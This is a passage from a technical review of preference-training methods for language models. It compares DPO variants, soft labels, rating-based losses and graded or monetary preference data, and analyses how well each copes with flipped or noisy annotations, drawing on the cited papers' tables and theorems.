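−log σ( (2s − 1) × m )

The factor 2s − 1 is zero for an even split and 1 for a certain preference. In the example where noise turned a gap of 0.5 into −0.3, the Bradley-Terry formula gives the worse response a soft label of 0.57. At a margin of zero, GDPO pushes towards the worse response with a strength of 0.07, compared with 0.5 for DPO. Unlike cDPO, GDPO has no finite end point, so any soft label above 0.5 pushes the margin up indefinitely, only more slowly.

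The researchers trained PaLM 2-XS, a small Google language model, to write plans for everyday tasks. A larger PaLM 2 model provided the soft labels, wrote the plans used for comparison, and judged the results. GDPO won 85.5% of comparisons, DPO 83.2% and cDPO 76.0%. Yet cDPO was best on average at predicting which of two plans the judge would prefer. The paper explains that cDPO learns the preference probabilities accurately, while generation depends on which response is most probable. The choice of β may also have contributed to cDPO's lower win rate. cDPO stops at a finite margin, so a smaller β would have let it move further from the starting model, but the researchers used the same β for cDPO and DPO, and one three times as large for GDPO.

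They also tested GDPO and cDPO with wrong labels. Flipping a soft label of 0.8 turned it into 0.2, so the judge's confidence now supported the worse response. In a variant without flips, they replaced every soft label with its expected value under random flipping. With a flip rate of 30%, for example, 0.8 became 0.62. The table gives win rates.

| Method | No flips | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
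| DPO | 83.2 | 83.0 | 81.5 | 79.6 |
| cDPO | 76.0 | 73.4 | 71.7 | 70.6 |
| GDPO | 85.5 | 84.3 | 82.8 | 81.1 |
| GDPO, expected soft labels | 85.5 | 84.6 | 83.0 | 81.8 |

GDPO scored higher than DPO at every flip rate, but its lead was slightly smaller at 30% flips than at 0%, because GDPO lost 4.4 points and DPO lost 3.6. With one training run per setting and 861 test prompts, a difference this small could be chance. The paper concludes that GDPO mitigates the noise, but these results show no sign that soft labels made training less sensitive to flips. The test couldn't have shown much protection, because each flip reversed the soft label along with the preference, leaving no correct information about the pair.

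In the last row, which uses expected soft labels, no pair favours the worse response. A flip rate of 30% only shrinks the factor 2s − 1 to 40% of its size. Performance still fell by 3.7 points, nearly as much as with actual flips, which fits the earlier finding that random flips act mainly like slower training.

### Putting the score in the prompt

Zhang, Liu and colleagues change the training data but not the DPO loss. They turn each preference pair into two. If the responses are rated 9 and 8, the prompt in the first pair includes an instruction to write a response with a score of 9, and the response rated 9 is the chosen one. In the second pair, the instruction specifies a score of 8, and the response rated 8 is the chosen one. After training, the developer always asks for a score of 10.

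This reduces the unlearning of good responses because the two pairs have opposite effects that partly cancel. The model then mostly learns to connect the requested score with the kind of response. Only the ratings determine which response is preferred in each new pair, so a flipped label in the original data would again have no effect.

A wrong rating still misleads the model. Suppose the better response deserves a 9 but receives a 4, and the worse one receives a 7. The model learns to write the better response when prompted for a 4. When a user later requests a 10, the model extrapolates from the difference between the 4 and the 7, which moves it away from the better response. Other pairs can outweigh isolated errors, but a judge that consistently overrates long answers would teach the model to write long answers when prompted for a 10.

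The table shows their results for Qwen2-7B-Instruct on UltraFeedback. The win rates are from AlpacaEval 2.0, corrected for length.

| Training | Win rate (%) | Arena-Hard score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.9 | 24.3 |
| DPO | 21.5 | 21.9 |
| DPO with scores from GPT-4 | 31.2 | 30.1 |
| The same, with half of the original pairs | 29.6 | 26.9 |
| DPO with scores from the earlier DPO model | 32.6 | 28.3 |

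Doubling the data doesn't explain the gain, since half of the original pairs were enough for most of it. The instruction alone doesn't explain it either, since asking the ordinary DPO model for a score of 10 raised its win rate only to 24.4%. The method also raised SPPO's corrected win rate from 55.6% to 61.0%, whereas another round of DPO on the same data had made that model worse.

The run in the last row of the table used scores computed from the log-probabilities of a model already trained with DPO on the binary labels. These scores contain no information from GPT-4 beyond which response it preferred, yet they worked about as well as its actual ratings. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from training the model on responses of different quality with different instructions, rather than from the extra information in the ratings.

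### Adding the ratings to the labels

Viano and colleagues combine the label and the rating gap in one loss. They begin with the usual balance between reward and drift but add the rating to the reward. The best model is then

p(y) = p₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β + rating(y)/β₁) / Z

where a small β₁ gives the ratings a large influence. Solving for r and inserting it into the Bradley-Terry loss, as in the derivation of DPO, gives their rating DPO, or RDPO:

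−log σ(m − t × g), where t = β/β₁

The number t represents how much the ratings are trusted. When t is zero, the loss is ordinary DPO. Meta trained Llama 2 with a simpler version of this idea, using three fixed values in place of t × g.

In this example, the label is flipped but the ratings are correct. The rejected response is better by 2, so the rating gap is −2. The model also favours that response by 2, so the margin is −2. DPO pushes the model towards the worse response with weight σ(2) = 0.88, while RDPO with t = 1 does so with weight σ(−2 + 2) = 0.50. If the same two responses are labelled correctly, the gap and margin are both 2, and the weight is 0.12 under DPO and 0.50 under RDPO. It therefore takes one correct label to cancel a flipped one under RDPO and about seven under DPO.

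The ratings weaken the pull of the flipped label but do not remove it. If a push at full weight moves the margin by 1, training on this flipped pair alone reverses the model's preference in eight steps, compared with three for DPO. With t = 4, it would take more than 2,500 steps. Over many similar pairs with correct ratings, the margin of the better response settles at

t × (true gap) + ln((1 − ε)/ε)

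With t = 1, a gap of 2 and 10% flips, that is 4.2 instead of 2.2.

RDPO has two relatives. RIPO replaces the logistic loss with a squared one, (m − t × g − ½)². ML-RDPO treats the label and the rating gap as separate measurements of the same true gap and adds their losses:

−log σ(m) + (g − m)² / (2V)

V is the assumed variance of the error in the rating gap. A smaller V gives the ratings more influence, and the loss approaches distillation as V shrinks. Because the two terms are separate, ML-RDPO can also train on pairs that have a label but no ratings. It still did better than DPO when only half of the pairs had ratings.

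The table compares the end points of training on a single pair whose responses truly differ by 2, with t and η both set to 1. In one column only the label is wrong, and in the other only the ratings are wrong, because they are swapped.

| Loss | Label flipped, ratings correct | Label correct, ratings swapped |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | Worse response leads without limit | Better response leads without limit |
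| Distillation, Nvidia's loss | Better response leads by 2 | Worse response leads by 2 |
| RDPO | Worse response leads without limit, but more slowly | Better response leads without limit, but more slowly |
| RIPO | Better response leads by 1.5 | Worse response leads by 1.5 |
| ML-RDPO, V = 1 | Better response leads by 1.2 | Worse response leads by 1.2 |

No loss correctly handles both a wrong label and a wrong rating, because a single pair doesn't show which of the two is wrong. In the long run RDPO follows the label, while the other losses, except DPO, follow the ratings. Distillation or ML-RDPO is therefore a better choice than RDPO for a developer who mainly worries about flipped labels, provided the ratings come from a better source than the labels.

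### What the theorems promise

The guarantee for RDPO compares two kinds of error. Let E₁ be the average squared difference between the rating gap and the true reward gap. Let E₂ be the corresponding bound on the error when a model learns from labels alone, which is proportional to

R² × e^(4R) / N

for N pairs and a largest possible reward of R. If the developer sets the trust t to E₂/E₁, the trained model falls short of the best one by at most the order of

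√( C × min(E₁, E₂) )

where C is smaller when the dataset better covers the responses that the models might give. Apart from constants, RDPO is then as good as the better of the two sources. With accurate ratings, the guarantee improves on DPO's, and with poor ratings, it is no worse.

E₂ shrinks as the dataset grows, but E₁ doesn't, because more pairs don't correct a consistent bias in the ratings. The recommended trust in them therefore falls towards zero as labels accumulate.

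For ML-RDPO, the corresponding shortfall is at most of order

√( C × min(e^R × R², R² + V) / N )

leaving out a logarithmic factor. This is the "exponential improvement" that Viano and colleagues claim. Learning from labels involves a factor that grows exponentially with the reward range, and learning from ratings doesn't. With R = 5 and a typical error of two points in the rating gap, so that V = 4, the two expressions in the bracket are about 3,700 and 29. ML-RDPO would need about 130 times fewer pairs for the same guarantee.

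Labels give little information about the size of large gaps. Telling a gap of 5 from a gap of 6 takes thousands of labels, while a rating measures the gap directly.

The improvement is exponential in the range of rewards, not in the number of pairs. The theorem compares upper bounds, so it doesn't prove that DPO needs so much data in practice, though researchers conjecture that the exponential factor is unavoidable when learning from a fixed set of labels. A developer who only needs the right order of two responses gains much less, because clear-cut pairs are the easiest to order from labels.

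The most important limitation for the question of flipped labels is that both theorems assume annotators choose according to the Bradley-Terry model, without slips or biases. The theorems therefore show robustness to wrong ratings, but not to labels flipped by slips or biases. The theorem for ML-RDPO also requires the rating errors to average zero, so it does not cover a judge that consistently favours long responses.

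### Tests with accurate and corrupted ratings

Viano and colleagues trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then judged the models' answers against GPT-4's on two benchmarks. RDPO ranked first in three of the six comparisons and second or third in the others. ML-RDPO ranked first in two, and Nvidia's loss in one. Methods that used only labels or only ratings did worse.

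The advantage depends strongly on the amount of trust. The table shows AlpacaEval win rates from their search for good settings. The starting model, Zephyr-7B, scored 15.1% before preference training.

| Trust in the ratings (t) | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11.7 |
| 1 | 23.4 |
| 4 | 17.8 |
| 10 | 16.0 |
| 12.5 | 15.2 |

Setting the trust too high erased nearly all of the gain, even with uncorrupted ratings. One likely cause is that more trust also weakens the drift penalty. If the ratings equalled the true rewards, RDPO with β = 0.1 and t = 1 would have the same optimal model as DPO with β = 0.05. With t = 4, the equivalent DPO β would be 0.02. A fair test of the ratings' contribution would therefore compare RDPO with DPO at several values of β, but the main experiments used only β = 0.1 for DPO.

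At t = 0.1, where RDPO is nearly DPO, the model performed worse than it had before training. This suggests that the common settings were a poor fit for DPO, which would make the gain from ratings look larger.

ML-RDPO worked best with V = 1/100. Taken literally, this value means that GPT-4's rating gaps are typically off by a tenth of a point on a ten-point scale, which is hard to believe. At this setting, the rating term dominates and ML-RDPO is almost the same as distillation. Yet ML-RDPO did better than distillation overall, perhaps because distillation used a learning rate ten times lower.

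To test robustness, Llama-3.1-8B was trained with RDPO after the ratings of the chosen and rejected responses were swapped in 0, 10 or 30% of the pairs. As the share of swapped ratings grew, performance worsened quickly when t, the trust placed in the ratings, was 4, but barely changed when t was 1. Adding random noise to the ratings had a similar effect, and lower trust also did better on two other models when the noise was strong.

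The formula for the best model helps explain the difference. With plenty of labels, the final margin is the true gap plus t times the rating gap. If the true gap is 2 and swapped ratings make it look like −2, moderate trust (t = 1) gives a margin of 0, which is a tie, and high trust (t = 4) gives −6, which reverses the preference. When a pair has only one label and it is correct, swapped ratings weaken RDPO's push but can't reverse it. At a margin of zero, the push falls from 0.5 under DPO to 0.12 with t = 1 and 0.0003 with t = 4, so with high trust the pair hardly contributes to training.

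Viano and colleagues conclude that however bad the ratings are, some value of β₁ makes RDPO at least as good as DPO. This has to be true, because a large enough β₁ turns RDPO into DPO. Choosing the value is difficult in practice because the value the theorem recommends depends on the error of the ratings, which a developer can't measure without pairs whose true gaps are known.

How much to trust the ratings depends on the model as well as on their accuracy. For SmolLM2-1.7B, a much smaller model, the best β₁ was 0.005 instead of 0.1, although the ratings came from the same dataset. The researchers say their theory doesn't capture this dependence. A developer would have to tune the trust for each model by measuring the quality of its answers, and if the judge of those answers shares the ratings' biases, the developer will end up trusting the ratings too much.

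### When the labels come from the ratings

The swap test corrupts ratings and leaves the labels alone, so it can't show whether ratings protect against flipped labels. It may also make RDPO look more robust to wrong ratings than it would be in practice. When the researchers swapped two ratings, UltraFeedback's label still recorded the order of GPT-4's original ratings and could counteract the swap. If GPT-4 had rated the wrong response higher, the label would have been wrong too.

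ML-RDPO's derivation assumes that, for two given responses, errors in the label are independent of errors in the rating gap. But in UltraFeedback, the sign of the original rating gap determines the label, so adding the label and rating terms counts the same evidence twice, including its mistakes.

In the example from the beginning, the better response truly leads by 0.5, but the ratings put the worse one ahead by 0.3 and the label matches the ratings. Distillation stops when the worse response leads by 0.3. ML-RDPO with V = 1 stops when it leads by 0.6, because the label adds a push in the same direction. RDPO with t = 1 starts with a push of 0.57 towards the worse response, slightly more than DPO's 0.50, and never stops. Combining labels and ratings can therefore increase the harm from a rating error when the labels come from the ratings. Losses that use only the rating gap still limit that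 harm.

In the other experiments, too, the ratings and labels were not independent. The reward model that ranked most of Nvidia's pairs also supplied the rating gaps. In the tests of soft labels, the researchers converted the AI judge's soft labels into binary ones. Fisch and colleagues did the reverse and trained the reward model on the labels. In each case, the numbers can show how strong a preference is, but they provide little separate evidence about whether it is right.

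None of the experiments described here flips preference labels while keeping ratings from an independent source. This test would need one group of annotators to compare responses and another to rate them individually. Researchers could then flip 10 to 30% of the labels, leave the ratings unchanged, and train the same model with DPO, a robust loss without ratings, distillation and ML-RDPO. They would also have to train each method on the unflipped labels. If a method with ratings beat DPO by the same amount with and without the flips, the ratings would be useful but would not have made training less sensitive to flips.

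## Whether ratings are reliable enough to help

Ratings collected separately from the labels can expose flipped labels even if the ratings are fairly poor. Suppose 20% of labels are flipped and the ratings put the two responses in the wrong order in 19% of pairs, the rate calculated earlier for a single rater and a true gap of one point. If the errors are independent, the label and the ratings agree on 69% of pairs, and only 5.5% of the labels on those pairs are wrong. If the ratings misordered 30% of pairs, about 10% of the labels they agreed with would be wrong, still half the original 20%.

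When a label and a rating gap disagree, the ratings are more likely to be right only if their error rate is lower than the labels'. In this example the two are almost equally reliable, so the label is wrong in about half of the disagreements. Distillation and ML-RDPO, which follow the ratings, would therefore gain nothing from correcting labels here. A developer who only discards the contradictory pairs can use much less reliable ratings, but also throws away many correct labels.

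### How ratings go wrong

Some raters score generously and others strictly, and these biases can change over time. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) gives this as a reason to prefer comparisons, which need no shared scale. The problem matters most when different people score the two responses. With random noise of 0.8 points and a true gap of one point, ratings put 19% of pairs in the wrong order. If strictness also varies between raters with a standard deviation of one point, that share rises to 29%.

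Raters also differ in how much of the scale they use. One might use the whole range from 1 to 10 and put two responses six points apart, while another stays between 6 and 9 and puts the same responses two points apart. They agree on the order, but a model trained to match the rating gap would learn a margin three times as large from the first rater. Dividing each rater's scores by the spread of those scores removes this difference, provided the raters saw responses of similar quality.

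When a judge gives most responses the same few scores, many pairs tie. If it gives an 8 to half of all responses, a 9 to 30% and a 7 to 20%, and the scores within a pair are unrelated, 38% of pairs tie. Tied ratings can't be used to check a label. A loss that fits the model's reward gap to the rating gap treats a tie as a target of zero, which erases the preference the label recorded.

### Scoring and comparing the same items

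If people compared two things by privately scoring each one, two ratings would contain everything a comparison does and more, since checking which is higher turns them into a comparison. Shah and colleagues tested this with seven tasks on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk. They recruited 100 workers for each task and randomly assigned them to give numbers or to compare items two at a time. They then turned the numbers into comparisons, counting a tie as half an error.

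The table uses figures from *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015), a later and longer paper on the same seven tasks. Its figures for several tasks differ somewhat from the earlier ones. The last two tasks have no correct answer, so their rows show how often workers disagreed with each other.

| Task | Comparing | Scoring, then ordering |
|---|---|---|
| Area of a circle | 6% | 17% |
| Age of a person in a photograph | 13% | 17% |
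| Distance between cities | 17% | 20% |
| Pitch of a piano note | 20% | 29% |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 42% |
| Relevance of an image to a search | 31% | 35% |
| Quality of an advertising tagline | 44% | 42% |

Comparing produced fewer errors than scoring in all five tasks with a correct answer, so people evidently don't compare by scoring first. But with about 50 workers per version, only the differences for circles and piano notes are clearly larger than chance would produce. In the last two tasks, which are the most like judging a chatbot's answers, comparing was four points better in one and slightly worse in the other.

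Workers also finished the comparing version faster, usually in about half to three-quarters of the time. Much of this saving is probably because both versions covered the same items, and grouping them into pairs halved the number of answers. The saving may not carry over to long responses, where annotators spend most of their time reading and must read both responses either way.

### The noise at which ratings win

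A rating can still be the better choice when it produces more errors of order, because it also measures distance. Shah and colleagues compared the two under simple models. A rating equals the item's true quality plus normally distributed noise with standard deviation s. A comparison adds noise with standard deviation σ to the true gap and reports only the sign of the result. With d items and n answers spread evenly, the average squared error of the estimated qualities is

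s² × d/n

for ratings, which is just the variance of an average of n/d scores. For comparisons, the error of the best possible method in the worst case lies between

0.0008 × κ × σ² × d/n and (5/κ²) × σ² × d/n

where κ depends on how large the quality differences can be relative to σ and never exceeds ¼. Both errors shrink in proportion to 1/n. More data therefore never changes which method is better, and the choice depends only on the noise in each kind of answer and the range of qualities.

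But the theorem leaves most realistic cases undecided. Even at κ = ¼, it guarantees a win for comparisons only if s is about nine times σ, and a win for ratings only if s is less than a seventieth of σ. The researchers acknowledge that the constants need tightening.

A calculation for a single pair gives a more useful threshold. Two ratings measure the gap with noise √2 × s. The table shows how much information one comparison with the same noise gives about the size of the gap, relative to two ratings.

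| True gap, in units of the noise | Better response wins | Information in one comparison, relative to two ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 64% |
| 1 | 84% | 44% |
| 2 | 98% | 13% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 1.5% |

When two responses are close in quality, a comparison needs about 20% less noise than the difference between two ratings to be as informative as those ratings. When one response is clearly better, almost no realistic reduction in noise is enough, because everybody picks the same response and their choices no longer show how far apart the two are. If the developer only wants to know which response is better, this loss of information doesn't matter, and the method with less noise is better regardless of how far apart the responses are.

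For three of the tasks, Shah and colleagues also estimated the qualities themselves from the answers of five workers at a time. Rank correlation is 1 if the estimated order matches the true order and 0 if the two are unrelated.

| Task | Squared error, comparing | Squared error, scoring | Rank correlation, comparing | Rank correlation, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistakes | 0.358 | 0.350 | 0.28 | 0.13 |
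| City distances | 0.168 | 0.330 | 0.55 | 0.09 |
| Piano notes | 0.444 | 0.508 | 0.51 | 0.30 |

Comparisons gave the better order in every task and the smaller squared error in two of them, but the result for distances is doubtful. If scores misorder 20% of distance pairs, as the later paper reports, their rank correlation should be around 0.6 even for one worker. The 2014 paper gave an error rate of 46%, which corresponds to a rank correlation of 0.08. The estimate in the table seems to match that older error rate, although the later paper reprints the estimate beside the new rate. Apart from the distance task, the squared errors are nearly equal for spelling and moderately smaller with comparisons for piano notes.

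### When the same pair gets both

Studies of language-model feedback have also checked ratings against direct comparisons. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), which describes a "feedback inconsistency problem", converts the ratings of two responses into a verdict (first better, second better, or equal) and counts the pair as consistent if the direct comparison gave the same verdict. The ratings in HelpSteer2 allow a similar check because *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) added direct preferences to them.

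Ordinary noise is enough to produce inconsistency by this definition. Take the earlier rater who gives whole numbers and, when the true gap is half a point, orders the two responses correctly 50% of the time, reverses them 20% of the time and ties them 30% of the time. If this person "compared" the responses by silently rating them again, the two verdicts would match only 38% of the time. With a true gap of two points, they would match 82% of the time. Low consistency on close calls therefore doesn't show that ratings are worse than comparisons or that they measure something else.

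High consistency doesn't prove accuracy either. An annotator who overlooks a false claim will probably both prefer the response that contains it and rate that response higher. The calculation at the start of this section assumed independent errors, so it fails for such mistakes. Asking a different person, or giving the rater a reference answer, makes the errors more independent than asking the same person twice.

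### Asking what an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, argue that labels omit something no labelling effort can restore. They offer a proof, which goes as follows:

1. Two models differ on only two prompts. The first model gives the better answer to one prompt, and the second model gives the better answer to the other.
2. Two developers agree on which answer is better for each prompt, but they disagree about which prompt matters more. One prefers the first model overall and the other prefers the second.
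3. Both developers would label every preference pair identically, so their datasets are the same.
4. Any training method that sees only the labels must choose the same model for both developers, and for one of them that is the wrong model.

In one illustration, one model fixes a dangerous medical error, an improvement worth 100, while the other improves the style of two answers by 0.2 each. The labels record one win for the first model and two for the second.

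Every label in this proof is correct, so the theorem, which concerns trade-offs between prompts, is not evidence that ratings make training less sensitive to flipped labels. It also matters only when a model cannot give the better answer to both prompts. To show that such trade-offs occur, the researchers tracked 100 held-out pairs during a DPO run and found that 27% of them ended with a higher loss than they began with. Trade-offs could explain this, but flipped labels in the held-out set would also produce it, because the loss on a flipped pair rises as the model learns the right preference.

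The proof applies only to comparisons of answers to the same prompt. If a developer also said which of the two improvements matters more, the two datasets would differ and the proof's third step would fail. In the three-prompt example, however, a ranking that placed 100 above each 0.2 wouldn't show whether 100 exceeds the sum of the 0.2s.

The Bradley-Terry model works without numerical ratings by estimating how much better one response is from how often it wins. Whitfill and Slocum argue that this frequency measures how obvious an improvement is, not necessarily how much it matters. Nearly everyone would reject an answer with a plain spelling mistake, and nearly everyone would reject dangerous medical advice, so the win rates would be similar even though the medical error matters far more. Their argument seems right, and it applies to any reward model trained on choices alone.

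#### The data and the loss

Five annotators gave more than 25,000 judgements of the most they would pay to get the better response instead of the worse one, on pairs from Chatbot Arena and Anthropic's dialogues. Economists use such questions to measure the strength of preferences because five dollars is worth five times as much as one, whereas a 5 on a rating scale isn't five times as good as a 1. The annotators said that giving an amount added roughly 6–10% to the time they spent on each pair. No money changed hands, so the amounts are hypothetical.

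The amounts can make sense. In one sampled pair, the prompt asked about common data structures. One response explained several, and the other was just the spreadsheet error "#NAME?". The annotator valued the difference at 6.34. For two acceptable explanations of the term "nuclear family", the amount was 0.13.

The training loss is (m − w)², where w is the stated amount. This is the distillation loss from the previous section with a person's valuation in place of a reward model's gap. Whitfill and Slocum prove that a reward model fitted to the amounts leads to the best available model if people state their valuations accurately and there is enough data on every pair of responses.

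Annotators enter the amount they would pay while ranking the two responses, so a misreading corrupts both the ranking and the amount. A wrong ranking then does more harm when the amount is larger. Each training pair had only one annotator. On a small separate set, different annotators agreed about 67% of the time. If that figure measures agreement on which response is better, and annotators' errors are independent, each annotator is wrong about 21% of the time, which is similar to the error rates for ordinary labels.

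#### How much the amounts improved

The researchers trained one model on the amounts and another with DPO on the choices. On held-out pairs, the squared error between margins and stated amounts was 56% lower for the model trained on the amounts, so the amounts must contain a pattern that a model can learn. But only that model was trained to predict amounts, and DPO does not fit its margins to the same scale. A fairer test would rescale the DPO margins first and include a model that predicts the average amount for every pair.

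They also argue that the amounts contradict Bradley-Terry because their distribution is more sharply peaked than a logistic curve. This argument fails because Bradley-Terry describes how random a choice is at a given gap, not how gaps are distributed across a dataset.

The most direct evidence comes from a small experiment in which annotators could state a preference between whole models. The two candidate models differed on only three prompts, and training adjusted a single number that mixed them. Training with the rated amounts favoured a model at least as good as the alternative in 90.3% of 401 cases, compared with 83.3% for DPO. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, the figures were 92% and 33%. The researchers had piloted several designs and expanded this one after promising results, so these figures may be somewhat too favourable.

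A simulation on UltraFeedback used the exact reward gaps from a reward model in place of human ratings of how much better one response is than the other. The resulting model gained 50% more reward than the DPO model and overtook it with about a seventh of the training steps. The same reward model scored the results, so the simulation shows what perfectly accurate ratings could achieve.

With the real amounts, the gains were much smaller. The table compares two 7-billion-parameter models trained on the new dataset.

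| Measure | DPO | Trained on amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Preference accuracy | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Preference accuracy, weighted by stated amount | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Preference accuracy, weighted by importance as judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Win rate against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

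The pattern fits the theory, because using the amounts shifted learning from style to substance, but the results are too weak to establish it. Both models were barely better than guessing overall, and their style scores match six and five correct answers out of nine. At a β of 0.01, accuracy was 65% with the amounts and 50% with DPO. At a β of 0.25, it was 34% for both, which is worse than guessing and suggests an unusual or very small test set. On three tests of knowledge and reasoning, the models differed by at most 0.4 points.

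### Comparisons with grades

A less demanding question is how much better the winner is, with a few fixed answers such as "slightly better" and "significantly better". The annotator still compares two responses directly and needs no scale for single responses. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, describe three ways in which developers have put such grades into the reward-model loss:

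- Meta subtracted a margin from the score difference when training Llama 2. In one version the margin was 3 for the strongest grade, then 2 and 1, and 0 for the weakest.
- Nvidia's HelpSteer2 project multiplied the loss by 3, 2 or 1.
- Others turned the grades into soft labels, for instance 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65.

Whether this helps with flipped labels depends on how confident annotators are when they are wrong. Suppose the reward model correctly scores the better response 2 points higher. The table shows how strongly one label pushes the score difference towards the response marked as chosen.

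| Loss | Correct label, strongest grade | Flipped label, weakest grade | Flipped label, strongest grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| No grades | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Margin | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Scaled | 0.36 | 0.88 | 2.64 |
| Soft label | 0.07 | 0.53 | 0.83 |

If annotators are less confident when they are wrong, about 1.2 confident correct labels cancel one flipped label under the margin loss and about 2.5 under the scaled loss, compared with seven without grades. But an annotator fooled by a fluent false answer may well rate it significantly better. The scaled loss then triples the weight of the mistake, and the advantage over ungraded labels disappears.

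Afsharrad and colleagues object that all of these numbers are arbitrary, and propose to learn them from the data. Their reward model places thresholds along the score difference. The probability of a grade that lies between thresholds a and b is

σ(b − gap) − σ(a − gap)

where gap is the difference between the two scores. Training moves the gap with a push of σ(b − gap) + σ(a − gap) − 1, which is zero halfway between the two thresholds. This limits the harm from a hesitant mistake. If "slightly better" covers gaps from 0.5 to 1.5, a flipped label with that grade stops pushing once the worse response leads by 1. The strongest grade has no upper threshold, so a flipped label with that grade keeps pushing without limit.

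The paper reports results for three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, trained on HelpSteer2 and its successor HelpSteer3, which use seven verdicts from −3 to +3. The version with symmetric thresholds had the best average in three of six comparisons on RewardBench and four of six on RM-Bench, another test of reward models. In the clearest case, Llama-3.1-8B trained on HelpSteer2, it scored 0.843 on RewardBench, against 0.802 for the margin loss. It also made 282 errors, compared with 433 for a reward model trained without grades. The paper also reports that the average error was 87% smaller, but each model's scores have their own scale, so part of that reduction may only reflect scores that are closer together overall.

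#### Grades under noise

Afsharrad and colleagues then replaced some training labels with a random choice among the seven verdicts. A random verdict points the wrong way three times in seven, so the flip rate is much lower than the share of labels replaced. The last column shows the loss relative to the 0.5 that guessing would score.

| Labels replaced | Approximate flip rate | RewardBench score | Share of the lead over guessing lost |
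|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0.843 | – |
| 25% | 11% | 0.804 | 11% |
| 50% | 21% | 0.757 | 25% |
| 75% | 32% | 0.722 | 35% |

Afsharrad and colleagues state that performance with 25% random labels matches the clean result. This is true on RM-Bench, where the scores were 0.655 and 0.654, but on RewardBench the model lost a share of its advantage about equal to the share of labels flipped. With about a third of labels flipped, it kept 86% of its original score, which is within the 79–95% that Shen and colleagues found for ungraded reward models with 30% flips. Shen and colleagues used different tests, however, and Afsharrad and colleagues didn't train an ungraded model on the same noisy data. These results don't indicate that grades protect against flips.

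Errors in the grade alone did much less harm. When the researchers moved labels up or down by one step, RewardBench scores stayed between 0.808 and 0.846, even when they moved every label. A one-step error can turn a slight preference into a tie but can't reverse it. Annotators can therefore be imprecise about how much better a response is, as long as they get the direction right. The scores didn't consistently rise or fall with the amount of noise, so a four-point difference between two runs, including the drop from 0.843 to 0.804, could be partly chance.

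### Which of two preferences is stronger

Annotators can also express strength without any scale, by looking at two preference pairs and saying which has the clearer winner. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* uses these answers in a modified DPO loss:

−log σ(m₁ − m₂)

Here m₁ is the margin of the pair with the clearer winner, and m₂ is the margin of the other pair. Training changes only m₁ and treats m₂ as a fixed number, kept between zero and a ceiling. The clearer preference must therefore end up with a larger margin than the weaker one.

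In the more realistic of its two experiments, GPT-4.1 judged which preference was stronger in pairs drawn from 5,000 UltraFeedback preferences. It declared a tie in 7.9% of cases and otherwise agreed with the order of the UltraFeedback rating gaps 75.4% of the time. A 3-billion-parameter model trained on these judgments won 62.2% of comparisons with plain DPO, while a model that used the rating gaps as margins (RDPO with t = 1) won 56.9%. When the strength labels came from the rating gaps instead of GPT-4.1, the two methods were almost level, at 62.4% and 61.3%. The larger advantage with GPT-4.1's labels may therefore come from GPT-4.1 being a better judge than the models that rated UltraFeedback. Asking GPT-4.1 for ratings as well would settle this.

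The loss could limit the effect of flipped labels, though the main experiments don't test this. The method defines a pair's strength as the true reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, which is negative for a flipped pair. A judge who applied this definition correctly would always pick a correctly labelled pair as stronger than a flipped one. Since training changes only the margin of the stronger pair, it would push a flipped pair in the wrong direction only when both pairs are flipped. At a flip rate of 20%, that happens in 4% of random combinations of two pairs. If the judge also picked the flipped pair in a quarter of the combinations where only one is flipped, the total would rise to 12%.

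This protection depends on how the judge understands the question. A judge who assumes each label is correct and considers only how much the responses differ would rate a clear-cut pair with a flipped label as a strong preference. Training would then use that pair more often than before.

### Ratings first, comparisons later

Comparisons reveal little about clear-cut pairs and ratings are imprecise about close ones, so a project can use ratings for the clear-cut pairs and comparisons for the close ones. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (Goldberger and Rudi, 2026) presents a method that does this when choosing the best few items from a large pool, such as job applicants or language models. Evaluators either rate one item thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or compare two items. The method allows the two kinds of answer to differ in accuracy and cost.

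After each answer, the method updates its estimate of every item's quality, then picks the question that, per unit of effort, most reduces the expected loss from including a wrong item or leaving out a right one. Early on, ratings sort the pool roughly into good and bad, whereas a random comparison might waste effort on the two worst items. Once the contenders are known, comparisons separate them more efficiently than ratings do. In simulations, the method substantially outperformed the few existing alternatives.

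Ratings and comparisons also reinforce each other. If A beat B, B beat C, and C beat D, a later rating of B changes the estimates for all four. But ratings can look more useful than they are, because they reveal the average quality of the pool, which comparisons cannot. An early version of the method rewarded learning this average, although it doesn't help to choose between items. The average doesn't matter in preference training either, because adding a constant to every rating leaves the gaps between them unchanged.

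A developer could collect preference data in the same way, by rating every response once and paying for direct comparisons only where the ratings are close. Goldberger and Rudi's results don't show how well this would work, because their method concentrates on items near the selection cut-off. A reward model also has to rank the mediocre and bad responses that a language model produces during training.
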